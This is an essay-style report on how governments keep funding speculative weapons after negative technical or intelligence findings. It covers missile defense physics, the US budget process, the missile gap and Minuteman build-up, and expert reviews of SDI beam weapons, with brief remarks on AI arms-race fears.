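# Military investment in speculative technology and evidence of technical limits: from the missile gap to AI

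## What counts as a technical limit, and who decides whether to keep paying?

Governments often pay for a weapon before anyone has shown that it can do its job. Most new weapons begin as speculative technologies of this kind. In some cases, governments have kept paying after their own experts reported that the weapon would not work as promised, or that the threat used to justify it was smaller than claimed. The best-known American examples are the missile build-up that followed a supposed Soviet lead in the late 1950s (the "missile gap"), a planned nuclear-powered bomber, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) of 1983, and perhaps the Golden Dome missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025. Military agencies have also funded several generations of artificial intelligence. This history is relevant to the still hypothetical question of what governments would do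 if AI systems stopped improving.

Much of the evidence comes from missile defense, because the United States has worked on it for so long. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, estimates that the country has spent about $400 billion in 2020 dollars on it over more than 65 years. The study concludes that nobody has yet shown any of the resulting systems to be effective against a realistic attack by intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), long-range rockets that can carry nuclear warheads.

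### How a missile flies, and where to hit it

An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes during the boost phase, and then the missile coasts. In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the warheads travel through space along with spent parts and any decoys. The terminal phase begins when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometers, and it lasts less than a minute.

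Defenders have the most time to intercept a missile during midcourse, but that is also when warheads are hardest to tell from decoys, because without air to slow them, light and heavy objects move at the same speed. In the terminal phase, air drag slows light decoys more than warheads and so separates them, but interceptors must already be close to whatever they protect.

*Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher, 2004) summarizes an earlier American Physical Society study of intercepting missiles while their rockets are still burning. This approach is appealing because a burning rocket has a bright plume that is easy to track and has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one early hit can remove them all, but the interceptor has little time to reach it. In the study's model, a liquid-fueled missile burned for 240 seconds. Even an advanced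 satellite sensor needed 65 seconds to detect the launch and work out a heading, and the interceptor had to arrive about 5 seconds before burnout, which left about 170 seconds for its flight. A solid-fueled missile burned for 170 seconds, and the interceptor could be fired no earlier than 45 seconds after launch, which left about 120 seconds. If commanders took 30 seconds to decide whether the launch was hostile, about 90 seconds would remain.

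Hitting the missile usually doesn't destroy its warheads either. They keep flying, and they fall short of the target only if the defender hits the missile before it has given them enough speed to get there. Kleppner and colleagues noted that if a North Korean missile were intercepted just early enough to save Alaska, its warheads might land in Russia.

### Three kinds of technical limit

Some limits follow from physical law. The Earth's curvature hides the start of a distant missile's flight from any weapon on the surface, as Spinardi (2009) explains in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*. Weapons in orbit face a different geometric problem. A satellite stays above one spot only in geostationary orbit, 35,800 kilometers over the equator, which is much too far away to catch a missile in its boost phase. Lower satellites keep moving relative to the ground, so at any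 moment most of them are in the wrong place. More money can buy more satellites, but it can't keep them above one spot. Engineers call the number that must be in orbit for each one close enough to act the absentee ratio. Kleppner and colleagues reported that roughly 1,600 space-based interceptors, satellites designed to destroy a missile by hitting it, would be needed to keep one or two within reach of a single launch from North Korea or Iran.

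Engineering shortfalls are less final. SDI's planners hoped that a new rocket, the Advanced Launch System, would cut the price of reaching orbit from about $25,000 a kilogram to less than $1,000. Nobody built it, but a cheap launcher was physically possible, which makes such shortfalls hard to judge. A program's sponsors can always argue that a few more years will close the gap, and sometimes they are right.

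A weapon can also work as designed and still lose a cost race, because an opponent's countermeasures may be far cheaper than the weapon itself. The American Spartan interceptor of the 1970s carried a nuclear warhead of over a megaton, yet according to one account in Spinardi's history, chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting scraps, could defeat it. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser in the Reagan administration, proposed that a defense should go ahead only if adding to it costs less than the extra attacking forces needed to overcome the addition, and a presidential directive adopted this rule in 1985. Whether a defense passes this test depends on the opponent's budget and ingenuity as much as on the hardware. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, argue that space-based interceptors still fail it, because effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia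 and China.

The three kinds of limit overlap in practice. Orbital mechanics sets the absentee ratio, launch technology sets the price of each satellite, and an opponent who builds faster-burning missiles forces the defender to buy more satellites.

### Evidence, and how it misleads

Even flight tests, which seem the firmest evidence, have limits. They are few, since each costs around $100 million by Spinardi's figure, and they never quite resemble war. Critics of the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system that now guards the United States from Alaska and California, complained that most of its tests repeated the same trajectory with the sun in the same position, and that the defenders knew the time and direction of the attack. Measurements can also be wrong. Early readings from SDI's X-ray laser looked promising until researchers traced them to the measuring equipment. Results can be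 misread even in combat. In 1991 the Patriot missile seemed to be knocking down Iraqi Scuds over Israel and Saudi Arabia, but most analysts now accept that it hit few, if any.

Failed tests can also mislead, by making a workable technology look impossible. The US Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, an attempt to destroy a warhead by colliding with it, missed three times before it succeeded in June 1984. The interceptors deployed today descend from it. An official who ended the program after the third miss could have cited the test record but would have been wrong about the technology.

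Where testing is impossible, governments turn to panels of experts. Much then depends on who sits on the panel, what they assume and who writes the summary. In the Fletcher report on SDI, the unclassified summary was optimistic, but the main text was much gloomier. The physicists whose work Kleppner and colleagues described assumed the attacker had early-1960s missiles and ignored countermeasures. Their negative findings are therefore stronger than their positive ones, since a defense that fails under such favorable assumptions would do worse in reality.

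Experts who call a technology unworkable may be right even when they are competing with its supporters for the same funds. Spinardi shows that missile defense had two rival groups of supporters. Army engineers in Huntsville, Alabama, favored ground-based interceptors, while a camp in Washington and the weapons laboratories favored space-based defenses. Each group dismissed the other's technology as unworkable. A Huntsville veteran explained some of the resentment by saying, "we thought we should get more money than we got."

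Intelligence estimates assess whether a threat is real, which is a separate question from whether a weapon works. The most formal kind, the National Intelligence Estimate, gives the agreed judgment of the US intelligence agencies and records dissents. Such estimates can overstate a danger or miss one, and either error can change military spending. When North Korea launched a three-stage missile in August 1998, some in Washington concluded that the agencies could not be trusted to foresee threats. Pressure to deploy a missile defense grew, although the launch had revealed nothing about the interceptors.

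When a system's design is uncertain, so is its cost. In 1987 a Pentagon panel reviewed the cost estimates for SDI's first planned system, some as high as $150 billion, and found none of them reliable. One reason was that the number of satellites needed depended on how long Soviet missiles burned, which Soviet designers could change.

### Who can stop a program

No single official decides whether a weapons program continues. The president normally sends Congress a budget request in early February for the fiscal year that starts on October 1. The president and the Pentagon can try to end a program by leaving it out of the request, but Congress can restore it. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested no money to buy the E-7A, a radar plane, but one Senate committee and one House committee each added about $1.5 billion for it, according to the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research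 staff of Congress.

The armed services committees of the two chambers then write the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy, imposes restrictions and lists the sums that Congress may provide. The act does not provide the money itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act stresses, but it is a fairly reliable guide to what Congress will fund. The directions in the committees' reports have no legal force, but agencies generally treat them as a mandate, according to a companion *Defense Primer* (2025).

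A different set of committees controls appropriations, which provide the money. The defense appropriations subcommittees can eliminate a program's funding, or reduce it if they judge that the program is not ready. In 2026 the House committee gave the Army's XM30 combat vehicle $320 million of the $840 million requested and called the rest "early to need". Both chambers must pass the same text. Ending debate in the Senate may take 60 votes, so 41 senators can hold up the whole bill, and the president can veto it, as the Service's earlier *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations explains. But blocking the bill to stop one weapon would also block funding for nearly everything else the military does.

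If Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that holds spending near the previous year's level. Under a stopgap, the Pentagon cannot start new programs or raise production rates without a special exception, so delay favors old programs over new ones. According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, 21 of the 27 fiscal years since 2000 began under a stopgap or a shutdown.

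Reconciliation bypasses much of this. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs particular committees to change spending or tax laws. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, so its supporters need a simple majority instead of 60 votes (Congressional Research Service, *The Budget Reconciliation Process*, 2021). The armed services committees draft the defense spending in place of the appropriators. A few dissenters in the majority can block the bill, even though the minority party no longer can on its own. The president requested $350 billion in defense money through reconciliation for fiscal 2027, and *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reported that the main obstacles had come from his own party. That package contained nearly all of the Golden Dome request, and a committee warned that dependence on reconciliation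 threatened the program (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026).

Reconciliation also weakens the link between evidence and money once a bill has passed. The 2025 law gave defense $156.2 billion, including $24.4 billion for air and missile defense. The Pentagon has until September 2029 to commit the money, so if a test went badly in 2027, Congress would already have granted the funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Funding in the 2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) notes that the law came without the usual tables tying each sum to a budget line. A draft had required the Pentagon to report its plans line by line, but that clause was dropped after the Senate parliamentarian reportedly found that parts of it broke the limits on what a reconciliation bill may contain.

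A president who changes course after that has limited power to withhold the money. *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that the executive may delay spending for certain reasons. It may also propose that Congress permanently cancel the funds, which is called a rescission, and withhold them for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress does not agree in that time, the money must become available again. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) records that no president won a rescission law through this procedure between 1992 and July 2025. The Pentagon can still cancel individual contracts, as the Space Force did in April 2026 with OCX, the ground control segment for GPS satellites.

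### A test for the cases

A simple way to compare the cases is to check whether funding ended, shrank, moved to another goal, continued or grew in the two budget years after a serious negative finding. One year is too short, because a report published in spring arrives after the president's budget request, and a stopgap spending bill may then hold funding at the old level for months. The comparison should use what Congress appropriated, since Congress can cut a request and still increase funding. Congress never gave SDI all that the administration asked for, yet funding for missile defense research tripled within three years.

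Two years can also be too short. In April 1970 President Nixon learned that Bell Labs, the lead contractor for the Safeguard missile defense, did not believe the system could perform its missions. The House did not vote to shut it down until October 1975, so Safeguard would correctly be listed as "continued" after two years, but the list would omit the shutdown vote. A change in funding also doesn't prove that evidence caused it. Safeguard began in 1969, when the Nixon administration reassigned a system meant to protect cities to defend missile silos. The hardware stayed the same, and protests from people who lived near the proposed sites were a large part of the reason for the change.

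Continued funding also needs interpreting, because officials may keep paying for different reasons. Some set the evidence aside. In 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a small missile defense aimed at China, although he thought a larger one against Soviet missiles would be futile. He later attributed the decision to "the political pressure" from Congress. Others dispute the evidence. Years after the small interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles were cancelled, former SDI director Henry Cooper insisted that a 1994 moon probe had shown their technology to be mature. Others accept the evidence but keep paying as a gamble. When Safeguard closed, the Army's program manager said that research would continue "as a hedge against the uncertainties of the future". Only the first group ignores evidence, and this is the hardest case to establish because it requires a record of what officials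 knew and how they responded.

The choice of cases also introduces bias, because historians write about programs that lasted long enough to become expensive or absurd. Few people outside the field remember Nike Zeus, an Army interceptor, or BAMBI, a space-based interceptor studied in the early 1960s. McNamara declined to deploy Nike Zeus in those years, partly because it would have been defeated by decoys and similar aids that the United States itself planned to field before Zeus was ready. Programs that ended as proposals have left even less of a record. Lists of famous failures also omit weapons that worked despite experts' doubts. The well-known cases can therefore show how a program continues despite evidence against it, but not how often this happens.

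## Why did the American missile build-up outlast the missile gap?

The missile gap was a mistaken belief about the Soviet Union, not about what American missiles could do. It is still a useful test of whether military spending follows evidence, because politicians justified a large weapons program by a supposed Soviet lead, and the intelligence agencies abandoned their belief in that lead in September 1961. Missile orders should have fallen afterwards if spending followed evidence, but they didn't. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, solid-fueled ICBMs kept in underground silos. The Air Force had wanted more than twice as many, but 1,000 was still about eleven times the number of ICBM launchers the Soviets had in mid-1963.

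### From bombers to missiles

The forecast of 500 Soviet missiles began as a forecast of 500 bombers. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers in flight, and Air Force intelligence guessed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. By 1956 the official estimate was that they could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode, explains how this figure was discredited. CIA economists studied the tail numbers in photographs of the planes and worked out that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed.

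The dispute was still unsettled when the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the agencies dropped their bomber forecast and predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. They had no solid evidence for this prediction. According to Kaplan, the Air Force had reused the number from its bomber forecast. At the time, the United States expected to have 24 Atlas missiles, its first ICBMs, ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

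Accounts differ on how much the agencies agreed at this stage. Kaplan writes that the Air Force and the CIA agreed on the 500. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, writes that the CIA forecast 100 missiles for 1960 and the Air Force forecast 500.

The Gaither report reached President Eisenhower in the same month. He had asked a committee of outside experts for a second opinion on how to improve warning of a Soviet attack and protect civilians. The committee also worried that Soviet missiles might destroy the Strategic Air Command's bombers on the ground. It wanted the Air Force to spread the bombers over more bases, keep some on alert and build hardened shelters for the rest. The report was secret, but the press soon learned of it, and Democrats hoping to win the presidency in 1960 drew attention to it. The Air Force took up the proposals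 that gave it a reason to ask for more aircraft and resisted the shelters, which would have weakened that case. According to Kaplan, the committee had no way of knowing how little evidence supported the missile forecast.

Doubts about the forecast began with a count of Soviet tests. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas, told CIA director Allen Dulles that the true number had to be much higher, because a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for service. Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, took up the claim. An interagency committee headed by an Air Force colonel looked for the missing tests and found none. Lanphier's reasoning was sound, but if the Soviets had fired only six missiles, it implied that the forecast was wrong.

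The CIA was slow to accept this. In August 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviets had carried out 25 tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected, and judged the program "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. The next estimate, approved in February 1960, was the first to focus on missiles on launchers, ready to fire. The table compares later forecasts with the launcher counts that CIA historians eventually established. The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, and the September 1961 figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. The rest come from Bird and Bird.

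| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, CIA or majority | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, CIA or majority | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (as of September) | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **91** | **91** |

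Thielmann reports that the Soviets had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of 1960, while the CIA historians count four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The two counts probably define deployment differently, but the forecasts look far too high by either one.

Army and Navy intelligence came closer than the others. In August 1960 they expected 50 Soviet launchers by mid-1961 and 200 by mid-1963. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took these figures seriously, partly because the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low estimate of the Soviet threat. That obvious interest did not make their estimate wrong, and the same was true of the rival camps in missile defense.

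### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

Many of the early forecasts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could have if they built them as fast as possible. Politicians then compared this figure with the number the United States planned to deploy. Thielmann calls this a comparison of apples and oranges. A fair comparison would have used either both countries' plans or both countries' maximum output.

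In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the new intelligence estimate dealt with what the Soviets intended to do, and that on this basis there was no missile gap. Senator Lyndon Johnson called a hearing and demanded to know why "the yardstick" had changed. CIA Director Allen Dulles replied that the agencies also had new evidence, but the senators remained skeptical. To a suspicious listener, the administration seemed to have eliminated the gap by changing how it estimated Soviet strength.

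There was a reasonable case for the old question. Intentions can change faster than factories, so a planner needs to know the worst an opponent could do. As late as June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, wanted the official estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have. The new question did not produce accurate answers either. Analysts still assumed that the Soviets wanted several hundred ICBMs soon, and in February 1960 they forecast 35 launchers for the middle of that year, when the Soviets actually had four.

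Restricted access made the confusion worse. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, including the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. RAND's strategists then relied mainly on Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against assumptions they considered cautious, such as an attack by 150 Soviet missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

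### The evidence that closed the question

To disprove the gap, the agencies had to show that missiles were absent from a vast, closed country. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956 and photographed the ICBM test range at Tyuratam the following year. The National Park Service, which preserves a Minuteman site, credits spying and U-2 photographs with proving Soviet weakness before the 1960 election. The CIA's histories are more cautious. The planes never covered most of the places where ICBMs might be, and Eisenhower halted the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. The flights ended for good when the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

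By then a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force replied that the agencies were missing the evidence, and some officers at the Strategic Air Command claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. CIA analysts countered that, judging from the American program, a force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, a workforce that even a secretive state would have had trouble hiding.

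Satellites gradually settled the argument over the missile gap. Corona, a secret reconnaissance program, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt in August 1960, and that one flight brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site. As coverage grew, analysts found that many suspected sites were unrelated to ICBMs or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in the spring of 1961 that Premier Khrushchev was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs.

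In February 1961, weeks after becoming defense secretary, Robert McNamara told reporters at a background briefing that there was no missile gap. He had spent the month before the inauguration working beside Gates, his predecessor, and according to Time's *Defense*, a report from the period, he already knew that American forces were much stronger than Democratic campaign speeches had implied. The official estimate took longer to change, and in June the intelligence agencies still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers.

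On September 21, 1961, the U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the number of deployed Soviet ICBMs to between 10 and 25. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy them. The first Soviet ICBM flew reliably, but it was huge, and its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. If so, the Soviets had responded to an engineering limit in the way that American analysts had failed to anticipate. The Air Force dissented, arguing that such a reliable missile must already be in service in substantial numbers.

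### How McNamara arrived at 1,000

Within days of the new estimate, the White House received *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which proposed 900 Minuteman missiles in silos by mid-1967, rising to 1,000 in 1968 and 1,100 in 1969, with another 100 on mobile launchers. The Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on mobile launchers by 1967. The Navy also wanted more submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Meeting all the requests for missiles and aircraft would have cost about $10 billion more over five years.

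He argued that the larger force would bring diminishing returns. His staff assumed that the Soviets would strike first and calculated what the surviving American weapons could destroy in return. In 1967, under middling assumptions, both his force and the larger one would destroy 79 percent of the industrial floor space in the 170 largest Soviet cities. Both would do badly against missiles in hardened silos, where his force would destroy 7 percent of the sites and the larger one 25 percent.

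McNamara told Kennedy that the extra weapons would yield "very little in terms of target destruction". That was true for cities but less so for military targets. Under his pessimistic assumptions, the larger force would destroy 97 percent of unprotected ICBM sites, and the force he proposed only 43 percent. The disagreement was therefore partly about what the missiles were for. McNamara rejected the aim of disarming the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought it almost certainly unachievable, because the Soviets could cheaply hide missiles in submarines or scatter them in silos. He also thought that pursuing it would be very expensive and might provoke an arms race.

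As a hedge, he also planned to expand Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month, so that new missiles could be in service about 26 months after they were ordered. He was confident that the United States would notice in time to respond if the Soviets built faster than expected. The spare capacity let him put off buying missiles that might never be needed.

The argument continued inside the government for two more years. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor wrote in 1961 that the services thought McNamara's program too small and a number of the president's staff thought it too big. By late 1963 the approved number was 950 missiles. Smith reported in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* that McNamara wanted to add 50 that year and the Air Force secretary wanted to add 200, and he suggested a number in between. The Budget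 Bureau wanted a smaller force than McNamara did, but he refused. Keeny (1963) wrote in *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* that the dispute would go to the president.

In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon, the budget director, recommended postponing the extra 50 missiles, slowing production of the last 150 already approved and delaying improvements to the first 800. Together these steps would have cut the 1965 request by $571 million. Johnson's administration approved 1,000 missiles anyway. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a later Defense Department memorandum, still recommended staying at 1,000.

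### Why the orders survived the correction

Campaign politics explains the early acceleration better than the final number of missiles. In October 1960 Kennedy said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s, and once in office he sped up both Minuteman and Polaris. He had promised to repair American defenses, so it would have been awkward to announce that they needed no repair. The final number is harder to explain this way because official figures made additional missiles look like poor value. The State Department has since published a comparison of possible forces for fiscal 1969. In it, raising the number of Minuteman missiles from 950 to 1,200 would increase the expected destruction of Soviet industry from 82 to 88 percent. With no Minuteman missiles at all, the other American forces would still destroy 57 percent.

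The record contains clearer evidence of bargaining with the services. The Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (1958) set a goal of 400 Minuteman missiles by fiscal 1964. By September 1961 the Air Force supported 600 for fiscal 1964 and 2,300 for 1967, although estimates of the Soviet force had fallen sharply in the meantime. A force of 1,000 looked moderate beside such requests. Gordon listed the arguments against his own proposed cuts, including that McNamara had already reduced the Air Force's figure substantially and that the other service chiefs had agreed to the result. A budget official who tried to change the number risked reopening the whole settlement.

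McNamara's strategic reasons for the build-up didn't depend on a Soviet lead. He wanted enough weapons to hit Soviet bases after absorbing an attack while holding others in reserve against cities. This reasoning still depended on forecasts of Soviet forces. His target list for 1967 included between 400 and 1,100 hardened Soviet missile silos, although he acknowledged that there was no evidence the Soviets were hardening any. The number of city targets stayed at 200. A lower forecast of Soviet missiles should therefore have shortened the target list and weakened the case for more Minuteman missiles, even if the strategy stayed the same.

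Production already under way also helped sustain the build-up. Of the $8.9 billion that McNamara requested for long-range nuclear forces in fiscal 1963, $6.9 billion followed from decisions made in earlier years. The government could still have saved some of that money by cancelling missiles it had not yet built, but budget reviews dealt mainly with additions. In 1963 even the skeptical Budget Bureau proposed only to delay missiles 801 to 950 and to add none beyond them.

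This evidence mainly supports bargaining and momentum as explanations, though strategy also provided a justification that did not depend on the gap. The corrected estimate helped McNamara refuse the Air Force's request for 2,300 missiles, but he did not use it to reconsider his own figure. By the two-budget-year test, the program continued and its approved size grew slightly.

### Does the episode warn against assuming an AI race?

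Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, sees a warning for AI in this history. He argues that experts in the late 1950s sincerely believed they were racing a dangerous opponent, and that the sprint they pushed for brought forward the weapons they feared. AI researchers and officials could make the same mistake if they became convinced that a rival was about to reach a decisive capability first. The 2022 version of the argument, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pairs the missile gap with the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb. It contrasts about 40 American ICBMs in 1961 with four Soviet ones, and argues that the sprint hastened a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It recommends finding out whether a rival is really sprinting before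 starting to sprint.

The best reply is that American leaders could not have known this in 1957. The Soviets had tested an ICBM first and could have built many more than they did. New missiles took years to deploy, so a government that waited for proof might have had no time to catch up. The Soviets were also building missiles, though slowly. The agencies later estimated, in a document published by the State Department, that 105 to 120 Soviet ICBM launchers were operational in October 1963, with about 220 completed or under construction at known sites. On this view, the competition was real and the Americans were wrong only about who was ahead. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), a commentary on today's fears of China, similarly argues that a government should still compete where a lead has real consequences for security, without treating every gap as a mortal threat.

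In 1957, uncertainty about Soviet missiles was a good reason to develop ICBMs, expand production capacity and pay for satellites. It was a weaker reason to build 1,000 missiles, and much of it had gone by September 1961. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63, March 22* (1963), published by the State Department, found no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match American numbers. McNamara had told Kennedy that future Soviet deployments would depend partly on American decisions, so the build-up may have encouraged the competition it was meant to meet.

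The Minuteman orders also expose a weakness in Belfield's remedy. The president's advisers received better intelligence and accepted it, but the planned force stayed almost the same size. Intelligence about AI may also be harder to get. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but according to the Bulletin article, software is harder to verify and a government can easily fake progress in AI.

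## What did reviewers find wrong with the Strategic Defense Initiative, and did its budget respond?

On March 23, 1983, near the end of a televised speech on the defense budget, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The full text, in Reagan, Cooper and Abrahamson's *From the Archive* (2023), is more cautious. Reagan said the work might last beyond the end of the century, promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime, and ordered only a research program. But he also asked his listeners to imagine a country that could destroy missiles before they reached its soil, which many people took as a promise to protect everyone.

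This promise set a very high standard. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads and a defense stopped 95 percent of them, 250 would still arrive. Planners therefore wanted several layers of defense, and above all weapons that could hit missiles in the boost phase. In April 1984 the Pentagon created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (the SDI office) under Air Force general James Abrahamson. The office first emphasized beams of light or particles, which can cross thousands of kilometers in a fraction of a second.

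The same month, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, judged the prospect of a near-perfect defense too remote to guide public expectations or national policy, as Spinardi recounts. In a longer report in September 1985, the OTA concluded that no defense could assure the population's survival if the Soviets were determined to prevent it. Abrahamson, by contrast, said, "I don't think anything in this country is technically impossible."

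### How the beam weapons would work

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, was the most detailed public review of beam weapons. It came out in April 1987, after 18 months of work for the American Physical Society by a panel of scientists from universities, industry and military laboratories. Two private foundations paid for the study, and the SDI office gave the panel classified briefings. A government security review then took more than six months and removed some details, including some about countermeasures. The panel did not estimate costs or review interceptors that destroy targets by collision.

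Chemical lasers were closest to the power they would need. In a hydrogen fluoride laser, fluorine atoms from a burner react with hydrogen to form vibrating molecules, which release their extra energy as infrared light. A large steerable mirror would hold the beam on a missile until its skin failed. Because the atmosphere absorbs this light, the laser would have to orbit, where its vibrations and exhaust would make accurate aiming harder.

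Two other types, the excimer laser and the free-electron laser, would have stayed on the ground, with mirrors in orbit relaying their light to the missile. In an excimer laser, electrons excite a gas mixture to form short-lived molecules, which emit ultraviolet light. A free-electron laser sends a fast beam of electrons through magnets that make the electrons wiggle and give off light. Keeping the laser on the ground avoided launching a huge machine, but the beam would first have to pass through the air. To correct for turbulence, the ground station would need a mirror with more than 10,000 small adjusters, while experimenters had used fewer than 100, at low power. Clouds could also block the beam. The panel calculated that five sites, far enough apart to have independent weather, would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one was clear.

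A neutral particle beam starts with hydrogen atoms that carry an extra electron. Because they are negatively charged, electric fields can accelerate them and magnets can steer them. The machine strips off the extra electrons just before the beam leaves, because the Earth's magnetic field would bend a charged beam. The fast atoms can pass through a missile's skin and damage the electronics inside. Air disrupts the beam, so the weapon would have to orbit and could not work below about 120 kilometers.

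The X-ray laser would have used a nuclear bomb in a defense meant to make nuclear weapons obsolete. A 1986 essay in the New York Review of Books described a bomb surrounded by metal rods, each of which could point at a different missile. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would turn some of its energy into X-ray beams. The X-rays would vaporize a paper-thin layer of the missile's skin and send a shock wave through the rest. Edward Teller, the physicist who promoted the idea from the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought that satellites would be too easy to attack. He wanted submarines to launch the device once sensors had detected an attack, but the launch would use up part of the few minutes available to respond.

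The next table compares what researchers had demonstrated with what the panel thought a weapon would need. The shortfall for the free-electron laser is calculated from the panel's figures for peak power.

| Weapon | Demonstrated by 1987 | Needed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride laser | over 200 kilowatts | over 20 megawatts | at least 100-fold |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules per pulse | at least 100 megajoules per pulse | at least 10,000-fold |
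| Free-electron laser | about 1 megawatt peak | 100,000 to 1 million megawatts peak | 100,000-fold or more |
| Neutral particle beam | the necessary voltage or the necessary current, in different machines | both at once, for long enough | about 100-fold |
| X-ray laser | laser action from a nuclear explosion | unknown | unknown |

The lasers needed precise aim as well as more power. The aiming error had to be less than a millionth of a radian, or about one meter at 1,000 kilometers. But a missile's exhaust plume is much brighter than its body, so a sensor that detects the launch cannot locate the body exactly. All the parts also had to improve together, because a powerful laser is useless if it destroys its own mirror.

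Bloembergen and colleagues found too little information to decide whether the weapons were possible, and estimated that an informed decision would require a decade or more of intensive research. Petras Avizonis, a panel member from the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that no basic science ruled the weapons out. The Physical Society's governing council took a stronger position than the panel and urged the government not to commit early to deployment.

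### What program scientists replied

Within a month, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization set out its objections in *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987). The office praised the technical chapters but called the conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". It also argued that the study was out of date, because the office's researchers had since run a free-electron laser in visible light and built an ion source with 50 percent more current than a particle beam weapon required. They had accelerated that current to 5 million electron volts, and the office called going higher "a modest extrapolation". But the panel had estimated that a weapon would need a few hundred million electron volts, so most of the hundredfold gap in voltage remained.

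Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, gave a group of House Republicans a more specific critique. They said that researchers had already tested a chemical laser at several million watts, less than a factor of ten short of a useful weapon. They admitted that no single device had yet combined the required power, efficiency and beam quality. The panel had counted only power at acceptable beam quality. That measure is more relevant because a poor beam spreads out before it reaches a distant missile.

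Wood and Canavan's objection about power supplies was stronger. They said the panel had claimed that a neutral particle beam would need a billion watts of electricity. A beam of 0.1 ampere at 100 million volts carries 10 million watts, and they assumed that producing it would take about three times that, or 30 million watts. At 300 million volts, which is closer to the panel's figure, the same calculation gives about 90 million watts, still less than a tenth of a billion. They also thought the panel had exaggerated the power a satellite needs for routine operation by a factor of 10 to 100.

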